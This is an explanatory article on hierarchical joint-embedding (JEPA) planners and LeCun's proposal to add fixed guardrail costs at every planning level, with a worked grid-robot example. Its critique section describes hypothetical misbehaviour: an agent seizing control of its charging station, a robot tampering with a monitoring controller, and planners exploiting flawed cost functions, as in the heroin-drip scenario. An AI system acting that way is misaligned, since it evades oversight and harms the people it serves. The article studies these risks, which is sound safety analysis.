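# Guardrail Costs on Subgoals in Hierarchical Joint-Embedding Planners

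## How a joint-embedding model plans, with one level and with several

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a machine-learning model that encodes observations such as camera images as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and predicts the vectors of later observations. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, proposed it in 2022 as the core of AI systems that act by planning. Such a system tries out sequences of actions in a learned model of the world, scores the predicted outcomes and carries out the sequence with the best score. In the design that LeCun set out in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, planning runs on several levels, from coarse to fine, and the objective at every level includes fixed safety terms, which he calls guardrails. A coarse level steers a finer one by setting it a subgoal, which is a vector with no description of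 what its numbers mean. To determine whether a safety term can evaluate a subgoal, one has to know where those numbers come from and what the finer level does with them.

### Encoder, predictor and latent state

A JEPA built for planning has two parts, which together form a world model. The encoder is a neural network that takes an observation, usually one image, and returns a vector, the latent state, that represents the situation. The predictor takes a latent state and an action and returns an estimate of the next latent state. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small world model with about 5 million adjustable weights in the encoder, 10 million in the predictor, and a latent state of 192 numbers. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reused this model as the bottom level of a larger one. Most of its simulated tasks supplied frames of 224 by 224 pixels,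 so the encoder reduced about 150,000 colour values to 192 numbers. Training determines what information each number carries.

LeCun objects to training a model to predict the next image itself, because the world is only partly predictable and an image predictor has to commit to every detail. Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that a network that must give a single answer learns to output the average of all possible answers, which is a blur. If a ball may roll left or right, the average picture shows a faint ball on both sides, a scene that will never occur. Most decisions do not need that much detail, and *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) points out that pixel predictors use much of their capacity on details that are irrelevant to control. A JEPA's encoder can leave out whatever the predictor cannot predict. A later section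 covers what it leaves out in practice.

The same freedom allows a degenerate solution, which researchers call collapse. Suppose training did nothing except reduce the prediction error. The encoder could then map every image to one constant vector, and the predictor would be right every time. Maes and colleagues block this with a second term in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \| F(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \|^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

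Here $z_t$ is the latent state at time $t$, $a_t$ the action, $F$ the predictor and $Z$ a batch of latent states. SIGReg projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and penalises departures from a bell curve along each one, so it penalises an encoder that maps every input to the same vector. Other groups prevent this by freezing an encoder already trained on a large image collection, using a slowly changing copy of the encoder as the target, or penalising low variance directly.

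These remedies keep the vectors apart, but they do not make the distance between two vectors, which the planner relies on, correspond to anything a person cares about. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* compares three anti-collapse mechanisms on a simulated task with a cup that can tip over. Under each mechanism, the latent space mixed tipped cups with upright ones, and planning failed in 38 to 52 percent of trials when the goal was forty steps away.

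### One planning cycle at a single level

The notation below follows Zhang and colleagues. $E$ stands for encoders, $F$ for predictors, $z$ for latent states, $g$ for encoded goals and $a$ for actions. The bracketed index gives the level, and level 1 is the finest. A subscript gives the time step, and a hat marks a prediction.

A cycle starts from two images, the present observation $o_0$ and a picture $o_g$ of the desired outcome. Someone who wants a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf supplies a photograph of the cup on the shelf. The encoder turns both into vectors:

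$$z_0^{(1)} = E^{(1)}(o_0), \qquad g^{(1)} = E^{(1)}(o_g)$$

The planner then proposes a sequence of $H_1$ actions, where $H_1$ is the planning horizon, and rolls the predictor forward. Each predicted state goes back in as the input for the next step, starting from $\hat z_0^{(1)} = z_0^{(1)}$:

$$\hat z_{t+1}^{(1)} = F^{(1)}\big(\hat z_t^{(1)}, a_t^{(1)}\big)$$

Nothing has moved in the world so far. At the end of the rollout the planner measures how far the last predicted state lies from the goal, and it looks for the actions that make this distance small:

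$$\min_{a_0^{(1)}, \dots, a_{H_1-1}^{(1)}} \big\| \hat z_{H_1}^{(1)} - g^{(1)} \big\|^2$$

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between matching coordinates. This term is the task cost, and a guardrail cost would be added to it. The version that Maes and colleagues use includes only the last predicted state, so it doesn't constrain the earlier states.

Once the planner has found a good sequence, it executes only the beginning, takes a new image and plans again. This is called model predictive control. It limits the effect of prediction errors, which grow as the rollout gets longer. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the strictest form, in which the system replans after every step; Zhang and colleagues replan after ten simulator steps. Dawid and LeCun say the key difference between their proposal and classical control is that the world model is learned, whereas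 in classical control an engineer usually writes down the equations of motion. They also contrast their proposal with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards after it has acted. In their proposal, the cost function is known beforehand, so the system can compute the cost of an action without taking it.

In LeCun's full design, the predictor also takes a variable that represents what the agent cannot know in advance, so that a planner can prepare for the average case or the worst case. The formulas above omit this variable, as do the models of Maes and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, which return one predicted state for each action.

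### Two ways to search

The objective determines which action sequence is best, but the planner still has to find it. Most planners of this kind search for it with either random sampling or gradient descent.

The usual sampling procedure is the cross-entropy method, which *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes step by step. The planner keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over whole action sequences, initially little more than a guess. It draws many sequences from the distribution, rolls each one through the predictor and computes its cost. It keeps the few with the lowest cost, moves the centre of the distribution to their average and sets its width to their spread. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, and the final centre of the distribution is the plan. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses 15 rounds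 for the single-level planner in its robot-arm experiments, drawing 2,400 sequences of six actions per round and keeping the best 20. The planner therefore evaluates 36,000 sequences before each move of the arm.

*Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) argues that this random sampling wastes information the model already contains about how the cost would change if an action were altered slightly. *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) adds that the method scales badly when each action consists of many numbers.

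The encoder and predictor are smooth functions, so gradient descent can calculate the slope of the cost with respect to every number in every action and shift the actions slightly to lower the cost. The calculus is the same as in training, except that it adjusts the actions instead of the network's weights. Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum, so Zhang and colleagues start from between 25 and 800 candidate sequences per level, take at most 90 steps with each and keep the best.

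Zhang and colleagues mapped latent distances in a maze that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross. At level 1, the distances were almost constant except close to the target, so a planner far from the goal would have no downward slope in the cost to follow.

### Adding a second level

LeCun often illustrates planning on several levels with a trip from his office at New York University to Paris, which nobody plans muscle by muscle. At the coarse level, the objective is to minimize the distance to Paris, and the first subgoal is to be at the airport. That subgoal becomes the objective one level down, where the steps are to go down to the street and get a taxi. *Embodied AI Agents* distinguishes the levels by timescale, since joint torques change every few milliseconds while an action such as inserting a battery takes seconds or minutes.

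In a two-level JEPA, level 2 has its own encoder $E^{(2)}$, which maps a level-1 state to a level-2 state, and its own predictor $F^{(2)}$. Each step of $F^{(2)}$ covers several level-1 steps, and the stride, $s_2$, is the number it covers. The predictor needs an input that summarizes everything the agent does during the stride, so another network compresses the lower-level actions into one short vector, the macro-action. In the maze just mentioned, one level-2 step spans ten time steps of eight motor commands each, and Zhang and colleagues compress these 80 numbers into a macro-action of four. They train both levels together, each with its own copy of the loss given above.

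Planning then runs from the top down:

1. Encode the present and the goal at both levels. The level-2 versions are $z_0^{(2)} = E^{(2)}(z_0^{(1)})$ and $g^{(2)} = E^{(2)}(g^{(1)})$.

2. Search for the sequence of $H_2$ macro-actions whose last predicted state comes closest to the goal:

$$\min_{a_0^{(2)}, \dots, a_{H_2-1}^{(2)}} \big\| \hat z_{H_2}^{(2)} - g^{(2)} \big\|^2$$

3. Take the first state that $F^{(2)}$ predicts under the winning sequence, $\hat z_1^{(2)\star}$. This is the subgoal.

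4. Search for the $s_2$ primitive actions that bring level 1 closest to the subgoal:

$$\min_{a_0^{(1)}, \dots, a_{s_2-1}^{(1)}} \big\| E^{(2)}\big(\hat z_{s_2}^{(1)}\big) - \hat z_1^{(2)\star} \big\|^2$$

5. Execute some or all of these actions, take a new image and return to the first step.

With three or more levels, each level's first predicted state becomes the target for the level below, down to level 1. In the fourth step, the planner passes the fine prediction through $E^{(2)}$ and then measures the distance in the coarse space. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* uses one shared latent space for both levels, so $E^{(2)}$ changes nothing there and can be dropped from the formula. The paper also measures distance by absolute rather than squared differences, which does not affect the logic.

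The macro-action itself stays upstairs. Level 1 does not unpack it into motor commands. It receives a predicted state and has to find its own way there. (In two of their four simulated environments Zhang and colleagues do add a small term that rewards agreement with the macro-action as well.)

Macro-actions also lack the physical limits of primitive actions, such as a motor's maximum torque. They are learned vectors, and an unbounded search could select values for which the predictor had no training data and its output is meaningless. Both hierarchical systems therefore store about 4,000 macro-actions from training and limit each coordinate of the search to the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the stored values.

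### A worked example

In this example, a wheeled robot starts at (0, 0) on a grid, facing east, and has to get to (3, 3). The level-1 state consists of the two coordinates and a heading that is 0 for east and 1 for north. $E^{(2)}$ keeps the coordinates and drops the heading. (No trained model has a latent state that one can read off like this.) The stride is 2, so a macro-action stands for two moves. To keep the arithmetic short, the upper planner looks only one macro-step ahead and considers three candidates. Its predictions are slightly off the grid, as a learned predictor's would be.

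| Macro-action | Predicted level-2 state | Squared distance to (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.9, 0.1) | 1.21 + 8.41 = 9.62 |
| B | (1.1, 0.9) | 3.61 + 4.41 = 8.02 |
| C | (0.1, 1.8) | 8.41 + 1.44 = 9.85 |

B has the lowest cost, so (1.1, 0.9) becomes the subgoal. Level 1 then tries pairs of primitive moves and compares each pair's endpoint with that subgoal.

| Moves | Predicted level-1 state | After $E^{(2)}$ | Squared distance to (1.1, 0.9) |
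|---|---|---|---|
| east, east | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.62 |
| east, north | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.02 |
| north, east | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.02 |
| north, north | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2) | 2.42 |

The twelve other pairs all include a move west or south and have a cost of at least 2.02. Two pairs tie for the lowest cost, one passing through the cell (1, 0) and the other through (0, 1), and the planner may take either. If a vase stood on (1, 0), the robot would crush it on the first route but not on the second. Both routes would still have a cost of 0.02, because no number in either state represents the vase and neither formula takes the cell in between into account. The robot makes its two moves, encodes a new image at (1, 1) and plans again. Two more rounds bring it to (3, 3).

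### Why planners want a hierarchy

A single level would be enough for a grid this small. Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons among the limitations of their single-level model and name hierarchical world models as the way forward. Planning further ahead with a single level is difficult for three reasons.

Prediction errors compound during a rollout because each prediction becomes the input to the next. To look two seconds ahead on robot-arm video, the fine model in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* needs up to 16 consecutive predictions, while the coarse model needs one. The fine model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the coarse model was more accurate beyond a second and a half. This is a fair argument for having both, but it also means that a distant subgoal comes from the model that is less accurate about the immediate future.

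The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. The grid robot has four moves, so a trip of six moves allows 4,096 sequences and a trip of twelve allows nearly 17 million. Two moves in a row can end in only nine different places. If each of these is one macro-action, three macro-steps give 729 sequences, and the lower level has to search 16 pairs of moves to reach the first subgoal. The saving comes from grouping pairs that end in the same place. If the upper level treated all 16 ordered pairs as separate macro-actions, it would have to search 4,096 sequences again. Continuous actions can't be counted this way, but compressing them also helps in practice. In mazes of medium difficulty, planners with learned macro-actions reached the goal in 95 percent of trials, against 52 percent for planners that strung the primitive actions together. On the robot arm, the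 published settings imply 216,000 predictor steps per decision for the single-level planner and 98,000 for the two-level one.

Some tasks also require moving away from the goal before moving towards it. Suppose the goal picture shows a cup on the far side of the table with the gripper beside it. The arm has to travel to the cup first, and as it does, its position matches the picture less and less. A planner that minimises the distance to the picture over a short horizon instead moves the empty gripper to its final place and stays there. A subgoal such as "gripper around the cup" avoids this, because every step towards it lowers the cost. Zhang and colleagues checked this along demonstrations by expert controllers in four simulated environments, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the cost falls at every step. The correlation was between 0.48 and 0.75 for the distance to the final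 goal, and between 0.89 and 1.00 for the distance to the next subgoal.

A subgoal helps only if the lower level can reach it. The upper planner sometimes produces a sensible route whose first subgoal is out of reach for the lower level because getting there requires a detour. In the robot-arm work, shrinking the macro-action to four numbers made this less common, because the more limited upper planner tended to propose subgoals that a direct approach could reach. The procedure has no feedback from the lower level to the upper one when a subgoal is unworkable, and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* lists such feedback as future work. When no sequence of primitive actions matches the subgoal, the search still returns the closest one, the robot executes it, and the upper plan changes only after the next camera image arrives.

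## The proposal to put a guardrail at every level

A planner that minimises only the distance to its goal will crush a vase in its way, as the grid robot did. LeCun proposes to prevent this by adding terms to the objective that training cannot change. His account of these terms has shifted since 2022, and some of the shifts affect what a guardrail could do for a subgoal.

### The fixed cost of 2022

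The agent that LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed acts so as to keep a single number low. He calls this number the energy and compares it to discomfort. It is a weighted sum over a state $s$, which may be the present state or a predicted one:

$$C(s) = \sum_{i} u_i \, \mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_{j} v_j \, \mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The functions $\mathrm{IC}_i$ make up the intrinsic cost, which engineers write and the system cannot alter. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for force overloads, dangerous heat or chemicals, and a low battery. He also suggests terms for curiosity, the company of humans, and an aversion to their pain, so the same module contains both safety terms and the agent's other objectives. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints", the term closest to what he later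 called a guardrail.

The functions $\mathrm{TC}_j$ make up the critic, which learns to predict the intrinsic cost that will follow a state. The agent stores each state with its time and intrinsic cost. Training retrieves a past state $s_\tau$ and the cost recorded some time $\delta$ later, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between $\mathrm{IC}(s_{\tau+\delta})$ and $\mathrm{TC}(s_\tau)$. For example, after a robot has been burned a few times, its critic would predict a high cost for standing next to a hot stove. The critic also represents subgoals.

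LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could drift in a bad direction. But only the functions are fixed. A separate module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the task. The formula doesn't require a weight to be above zero, and a fixed penalty for heat has no influence on the plan if its weight is zero. The inputs can also change, because the encoder and predictor that supply $s$ are trained. If further training alters the encoder, the fixed function receives different numbers for the same kitchen.

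The 2022 paper already contains a two-level planner. Its diagram shows a cost for the overall goal at level 2 and costs for the subgoals at level 1, with no separate safety term at either level. In that version, the higher level passes down an abstract action, which LeCun describes as a condition that the lower-level state has to satisfy. In the later talks, it passes down a predicted state. A guardrail that takes states as input can evaluate a predicted state directly, but to evaluate a condition it would first need to know which states satisfy it.

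### Guardrails in the talks of 2023 and 2024

In his slides for a July 2023 talk at MIT, LeCun separates the task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, from the guardrail objective, which he defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". On the next slide, he applies the guardrail costs to the entire predicted trajectory. On the slide about hierarchical planning, he writes that guardrail objectives "ensure safety at every level". He repeated all of this at Harvard in March 2024.

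He presents the idea as a diagram. In the notation of the previous section, the objective at level $\ell$ would be

$$\min_{a^{(\ell)}} \; C_{\text{task}}^{(\ell)} + \sum_{t=1}^{H_\ell} \sum_i \lambda_i^{(\ell)} \, G_i^{(\ell)}\big(\hat z_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where each $G_i^{(\ell)}$ is a guardrail cost, $\lambda_i^{(\ell)}$ is its weight and $C_{\text{task}}^{(\ell)}$ is the distance to the goal or to the subgoal from above. The sum over $t$ is what covers the whole trajectory. It would help the grid robot, provided that the level-1 state recorded where the vase is. With a guardrail cost of 1 for entering the vase's cell and a weight of 10, the route through (1, 0) costs 10.02 and the route through (0, 1) still costs 0.02, so the robot takes the second. The subgoal (1.1, 0.9) is the same in both cases, and a guardrail that evaluated only the subgoal could not tell the routes apart.

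LeCun also comes closest to saying what a guardrail would constrain in the MIT talk. He applies the architecture to a chatbot that plans its answer as a vector before it writes any words. One task cost and three guardrail costs evaluate the vector, and he says the costs could constrain factuality, toxicity and style. A language model then turns the finished vector into text. He claims that minimising the costs "gives guarantees" and makes fine-tuning on human feedback unnecessary.

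This chatbot is in effect a two-level hierarchy. The guardrails apply to the planned vector at the upper level. The language model below turns that vector into words, and the diagram shows no guardrail at that level. If the language model could decode the vector for a harmless answer into either a polite sentence or an insulting one, the guarantee would apply only to the vector. A guardrail on the decoded text would fix this, but the planner would then have to decode candidate answers while it searches.

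LeCun is more cautious near the end of the same talk, where he writes that guardrail objectives *can* make systems safe. His list of problems to solve includes two that directly affect whether a guardrail works: learning the cost modules, and planning with inaccurate world models while preventing bad plans in regions where the model is unreliable.

### The restatements since then

In a Paris talk from his time at Meta, part of which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, LeCun repeated that such systems should be controllable and safe by design rather than by fine-tuning. He has since become executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which builds world models for industry, robotics and healthcare. Its mission statement, which Conffab reposted, describes systems that plan action sequences to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails".

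LeCun gave the fullest recent version of the proposal in a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026. In the slides, *World Models*, LeCun (2026) writes that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints". He still draws guardrail costs along the predicted trajectory and at both levels of the hierarchy. The slides no longer include the word "immutable" or the sentence about ensuring safety at every level. The text beside the hierarchy now covers only the levels of abstraction and the subgoals that each level generates for the one below.

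In two other conversations published in 2026, LeCun does not mention guardrails. In the newsletter interview *AI for the Real World*, Gamble, an investor in AMI Labs, quotes him as saying that predicting consequences is the only way to build a reliable agent. Brown University (2026) reported a similar remark from the April lecture, that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. These remarks support giving an agent a world model, but an agent can predict that it will break a vase and still have no term in its objective that penalizes breaking it.

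The wording has become more modest, but the design has stayed the same. Sentences get cut from slides for many reasons, and LeCun has not withdrawn the earlier claim in any of these documents. He also has not added anything about the content of the guardrails.

### From New York to Paris

The trip to Paris is the only worked example with guardrails at two levels. LeCun draws it as two rows. The task cost is the distance to Paris in the upper row (level 2 in the numbering used here) and the distance to the airport in the lower row (level 1).

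The slide also lists what is still unresolved. For the whole journey, it lists taxi or train, Newark or JFK, and which airline. For the trip to the airport, it lists obstacles, traffic, and whether to hail a cab or call one. Some of these are the traveller's choices, but others, such as traffic, are facts he cannot know in advance.

With such unknowns, a guardrail's effect depends heavily on whether the planner prepares for the average case or the worst case. Suppose a collision has a cost of 100 and a fast route carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of one. The average guardrail cost of that route is 0.1, so an average-case planner will accept it whenever it saves more than 0.1 in task cost. A worst-case planner would count the full 100 and would hardly ever set out, since a collision is conceivable on most routes.

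Four boxes on the slide are guardrails, with two labeled "Guardrail1" and two "Guardrail2", one pair for each level. Every other part of the diagram includes some detail of the trip, but these boxes contain only their labels. LeCun gives no variable, threshold or formula for any of them, and he left them unchanged in 2026.

The lower pair is easy to fill. A guardrail for the taxi ride might use the distance to the nearest pedestrian or the speed of the car. For the upper pair, a rule against flying into a storm seems to fit, because a plan for the whole journey could represent the weather over the Atlantic. A rule against hitting cyclists doesn't fit so well, because the predicted state, "at the airport", doesn't include any cyclists.

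The labels also make the upper level look easier to evaluate than it would be. A reader who sees "at the airport" roughly knows the traveller's situation and can think of ways it might go wrong. A trained system would have a vector instead of a label, and a guardrail would have to work from the numbers in that vector.

### What the proposal leaves open

LeCun does not say who would write the cost for each level. He cites law-making as proof that people already know how to design objectives for powerful entities, and he expects engineers to improve the costs by trial and error in sandboxed tests. "Immutable" must then mean that the system cannot change its guardrails, while its developers revise them between versions. The comparison with law-making is weak in one respect, because a legislature can prohibit "reckless" driving and let courts decide what counts as reckless, whereas a cost function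 must itself score every state the planner considers, thousands of times a second.

The proposal also leaves open which variables the guardrail costs would use. Each level has its own encoder and its own vectors, so a function written for level-1 states can't be applied directly to level-2 states. Designers would have to either write a separate cost for each level or use a readout to recover the same quantity, such as the distance to a person, from each level's vectors. A readout would work only if the vectors at every level still encode that quantity.

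A guardrail could be a penalty or a hard limit. The phrase "objective terms" describes a penalty, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. In mathematics, "subject to", the phrase in the AMI Labs statement, introduces a constraint that no solution may violate. LeCun uses the two ideas almost interchangeably. In the 2022 paper, he equates reasoning with constraint satisfaction or energy minimisation. He also wants every cost to be differentiable so that gradient descent can use it, which points towards penalties, because a bare yes-or-no limit has no slope to follow. A planner that samples candidate sequences could enforce a hard limit by discarding any that break it.

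The difference appears when the levels disagree. If there are vases on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), the grid robot cannot reach the subgoal (1.1, 0.9) in two moves without breaking one. The best pair of moves that reaches it now has a cost of 0.02 plus the guardrail's weight. The best pair that avoids the vases is a step west and a step back, with a cost of 2.02. The robot therefore breaks a vase if the weight is below 2. If the weight is above 2, or the guardrail is a hard limit, the robot steps west and back, takes a new image, receives the same subgoal and repeats the two moves. A safe eight-move route to (3, 3) goes through (2, −1), but level 2 would have to propose a different subgoal, and it has no information that the current one is blocked.

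LeCun criticises the top-down procedure as greedy and suggests optimising the actions of all levels jointly. In the vase example, a joint search would count the guardrail cost at level 1 against the subgoal itself, so the upper plan could change. It would also reduce the computational savings of a hierarchy, because the planner would have to work out fine detail for upper-level plans it later discards.

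### The argument in five premises

LeCun does not set out the reasoning from guardrails to safety step by step. A reconstruction needs five premises for each level on which the argument relies:

1. Someone can write the safety rule as a cost on the states of that level.
2. Those states contain the information that the cost needs.
3. The cost and the predictions stay accurate for the plans that the search selects.
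4. The guardrail cost outweighs anything the planner could save in task cost.
5. The levels below carry out a safe subgoal without adding harm of their own.

If all five are true, the actions the system executes are safe with respect to the rule. The system could execute a harmful action if any one of them is false.

One requirement is that someone can write the rule down. A home robot's states might contain everything about a conversation with an elderly patient, its predictions might be perfect, and its guardrail costs might have enormous weights. But if nobody can turn "do not humiliate the patient" into a function of those states, the guardrail will enforce some other rule, perhaps one against raised voices, and the robot can still humiliate the patient without raising its voice.

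A guardrail, however well written, is useless at a level whose states lack the information it needs. In LeCun's own example of abstraction, a driver can predict roughly when the car will arrive while ignoring the details of the trajectory, other cars and traffic signals. A guardrail against running red lights cannot be evaluated at that level of description. LeCun also writes that a plan to commute to work can turn into muscle movements only once the agent perceives the obstacles and traffic lights on the way, which happens after the upper level has committed to its plan. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun explains that each higher layer drops details of the state below so that it can predict further ahead. A later section examines which details trained models drop.

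The guardrail has to be accurate on the plans the planner selects, which is a stricter requirement than being accurate on average. The robot-arm planner in the previous section evaluates 36,000 action sequences before each move. If all of them were unsafe and the guardrail wrongly passed one in 10,000, it would be right 99.99 percent of the time, but three or four unsafe sequences would still get through. The planner would discard the rest and choose among those. Errors in the world model have the same effect, since a plan that looks safe only because the predictor is wrong also has a low cost.

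In the example with the two vases, if the weight is below 2, the robot correctly predicts and evaluates the damage but still carries out the plan. Whoever sets the weight has to know the largest saving in task cost that any harmful plan could offer, which can be calculated in a grid. The configurator in the 2022 design adds a further complication because it can lower the weight of a fixed cost from one task to the next. A hard limit would avoid the need to choose a weight, but the system would then need a safe action to fall back on when no plan satisfies the limit.

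The last premise concerns what happens at the levels below the subgoal. The traveller's arrival at the airport may be entirely safe even if his taxi gets him there at twice the speed limit. A judgment that the arrival is safe applies to the ride only if something else, such as a guardrail at level 1, keeps the ride safe.

At level 1 there is nothing below but the execution of the actions, so if the first four premises hold there, the robot's actions are safe for as far ahead as level 1 can predict. The guardrails at higher levels would then be needed only for harm that lies further ahead. For example, a delivery robot can avoid every obstacle on its way into a tunnel that is about to flood, and by the time level 1 can predict the water, the robot may have no safe action left. Only a level that predicts further ahead could have rejected the tunnel as a subgoal. The upper guardrails are thus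 most useful where the predictions reach furthest, and by LeCun's account those predictions have the least detail.

### Byrnes's objection and Leventov's reply

The best-known criticism of the design concerns the first premise. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) accepts the architecture for the sake of argument and asks what code would go into the intrinsic cost. He finds only a few phrases about it in the 2022 paper and argues that nobody knows how to write the rest.

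Some of the terms LeCun does mention themselves worry him. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure people cannot stop it from recharging, and terms for pain and curiosity give it similar reasons. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with quite different goals benefit from control over their own situation.

To test the friendlier terms, Byrnes works out how an engineer might build them. People would watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether one of them is in pain. A neural network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting negatively. The engineer would freeze the network and install it as an intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people into beds on a permanent heroin drip, where they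 praise it endlessly. The scene could get the top rating for joy, company and praise and the lowest for pain.

Byrnes identifies two places where such a system has to generalise beyond its data. The frozen network must score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic must estimate the cost of plans unlike any that the agent has tried. The planner makes both problems worse because its search for low-cost plans will find those that the network or the critic underestimates. This is the third premise again, and he considers robustness to such inputs an unsolved problem in machine learning.

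Byrnes acknowledges that the rating scheme is his own guess at what LeCun might mean. He is also criticizing something broader than a guardrail, since the intrinsic cost LeCun proposed in 2022 has to supply all of an agent's motives, including kindness. A guardrail in the later talks could be as narrow as a minimum distance between a robot arm and a person. Engineers can write a rule like that, at least when the state includes that distance, so the objection is weaker against narrow physical rules at level 1.

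The objection regains much of its force at higher levels. The people who rated video frames for Byrnes's imaginary network could see what they were rating, but nobody can rate a coarse vector by looking at it, so the labels would have to come from the episodes that the vector summarises. One vector for "at the airport" may summarise both a careful taxi ride and a reckless one. The training data would then contain the same input with opposite labels, and the network could at best return a value in between.

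Search is a somewhat smaller problem at the upper level, at least in the hierarchical planners described so far, because their limits on macro-actions keep it away from the strangest inputs (though a combination of ordinary values can still be new). Instrumental convergence is a larger problem there. Getting control of the charging station takes hours or days, so a plan to do it would probably appear first in the long-range predictions. An upper guardrail would be the natural place to stop such a plan, but the engineer would need a cost that distinguishes gaining control of the charger from going to it.

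Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay, answered that a modified version of the design might be workable. He proposed adding a module, the Altruism Controller, to keep statistics on how much pro-social costs, such as the wellbeing of people nearby, and instrumental costs, such as energy and resources, contribute to plans at each level. He expects instrumental costs to dominate in fine motor control, such as when a robot opens a cabinet to find a knife, and pro-social costs to dominate in a plan for the day. If instrumental costs contributed much more to a plan than is usual for its level and context, the controller would trigger new planning at a higher level or have the configurator intervene.

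Leventov's proposal accounts for the hierarchy, which Byrnes's essay has no reason to do. What counts as a suspicious motive depends on the level, so a single threshold for the whole system would either raise constant alarms about arm movements or miss an odd plan for the week. Recording the shares would also add little work, because the planner already computes each cost separately.

The shares can mislead when used to check a subgoal, however, because a guardrail that works adds nothing to the final cost. When the robot avoided the single vase by going through (0, 1), the guardrail determined the route but contributed zero to the cost of the chosen plan. To find out whether a term influenced a plan, the controller would have to run the search again without that term and see whether the plan changed. Each term checked this way would add roughly as much planning work as the original search.

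The controller also depends on the costs it monitors. If the pro-social cost at level 2 is wrong in the way Byrnes fears, its share will look normal even though the plan is bad. The controller could catch a plan with an abnormal motive, but it would miss a subgoal that is dangerous because of something its vector leaves out. If the level-2 state omits the vases, for example, the subgoal between them has the same mixture of costs as any other. Leventov concedes that his controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it, and he claims no guarantee.

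## What V-JEPA 2, DINO-WM and their hierarchical successors have demonstrated

Researchers have built single-level and multi-level planners much like the ones LeCun describes, but none of the six covered here has a guardrail. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) plans the movements of a real robot arm at a single level. DINO-WM (2024) also has one level and plans in simulation. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (HWM) added a second level to both in April 2026. H-JEPA, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, gives every level its own latent space. FF-JEPA and WARP-JEPA (both 2026) replace much of the search with networks that propose subgoals or whole plans. LeCun is a co-author of DINO-WM, HWM and H-JEPA, so those teams knew of his proposal.

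| Planner | What it minimises | Where its subgoals come from | Guardrail term | Safety violations counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Distance from the last predicted state to the goal or subgoal image | Photographs from the experimenters, or none | None | No |
| DINO-WM | Distance from the last predicted state to the goal image | None | None | No |
| HWM | Level 2: distance to the goal. Level 1: distance to the subgoal | The first state that level 2 predicts | None | No |
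| H-JEPA | As HWM, but in a separate space per level, plus agreement with the macro-action in two environments | The first state that each upper level predicts | None | No |
| FF-JEPA | Level 1: distance to the subgoal. No search above it | A network trained on successful demonstrations | None | No |
| WARP-JEPA | The costs of H-JEPA, mostly over a short list of proposed plans | The first state predicted under the best proposal | None | No |

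These experiments included no guardrail and did not count violations, so they cannot show whether guardrails work. They do provide evidence on two of the five premises, which concern how well predictions hold up when a planner searches for low costs and what the lower levels do with a subgoal. A later section covers work by other groups that added safety checks to latent world models.

### A robot arm and a pushed block

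Meta trained the encoder of V-JEPA 2-AC on internet video. The predictor, which has about 300 million weights, then learned from recordings of robot arms how an arm's movements change the encoded scene. The version tested in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* learned from 96 hours of DROID, a public collection in which people operate robot arms remotely, and 30 hours of a similar collection called RoboSet. Nobody labelled what the videos show. Each action is a change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The only term in the planner's objective is the distance to the goal.

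Meta's original experiments supplied V-JEPA 2-AC with explicit subgoals for multi-step tasks. The HWM paper first tested it without them, giving the planner one image of the finished task and the gripper's final pose. V-JEPA 2-AC failed all 100 attempts to pick up a cup or a box and put it somewhere else, with five attempts at each of ten arrangements per object. It succeeded in 10 of 35 attempts at opening and closing drawers, and all 10 successes were on the two drawer tasks that a straight push or pull could solve.

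The researchers then prepared one extra photograph for each arrangement, showing the gripper at the point where it should grasp the object. V-JEPA 2-AC planned towards that photograph first and then towards the final one, and now succeeded in 80 percent of attempts with each object. The predictor could evidently handle the movements, but a person had to divide the task into two parts.

These photographs also allowed an informal safety check. The experimenter chose each subgoal and could see what it showed, so a picture of the gripper pressed against someone's hand would never have been used. Once the system produces its own subgoals as vectors, nobody looks at them before the robot acts, so any check has to be part of the software.

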